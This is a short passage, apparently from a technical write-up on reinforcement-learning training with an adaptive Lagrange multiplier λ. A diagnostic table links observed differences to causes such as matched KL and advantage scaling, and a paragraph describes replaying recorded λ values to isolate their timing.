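| Differences remain at matched KL, with tuned learning rates and longer training | λ changed the trade-off |
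| Scaling the combined advantage changes the results | The optimiser and clipping don't remove the scale |
| Scaling rewards alone changes nothing | λ applies to normalised signals, not to the original units |

When λ is adaptive, changing the learning rate also changes the policy's costs and therefore the path of λ. To keep that path fixed, the researcher can record λ in the original run and replay the same values in the rerun at matched KL. If the costs swing as much as before, the timing of λ is the more likely cause. If the swings shrink, the length of the policy's steps contributed to them.
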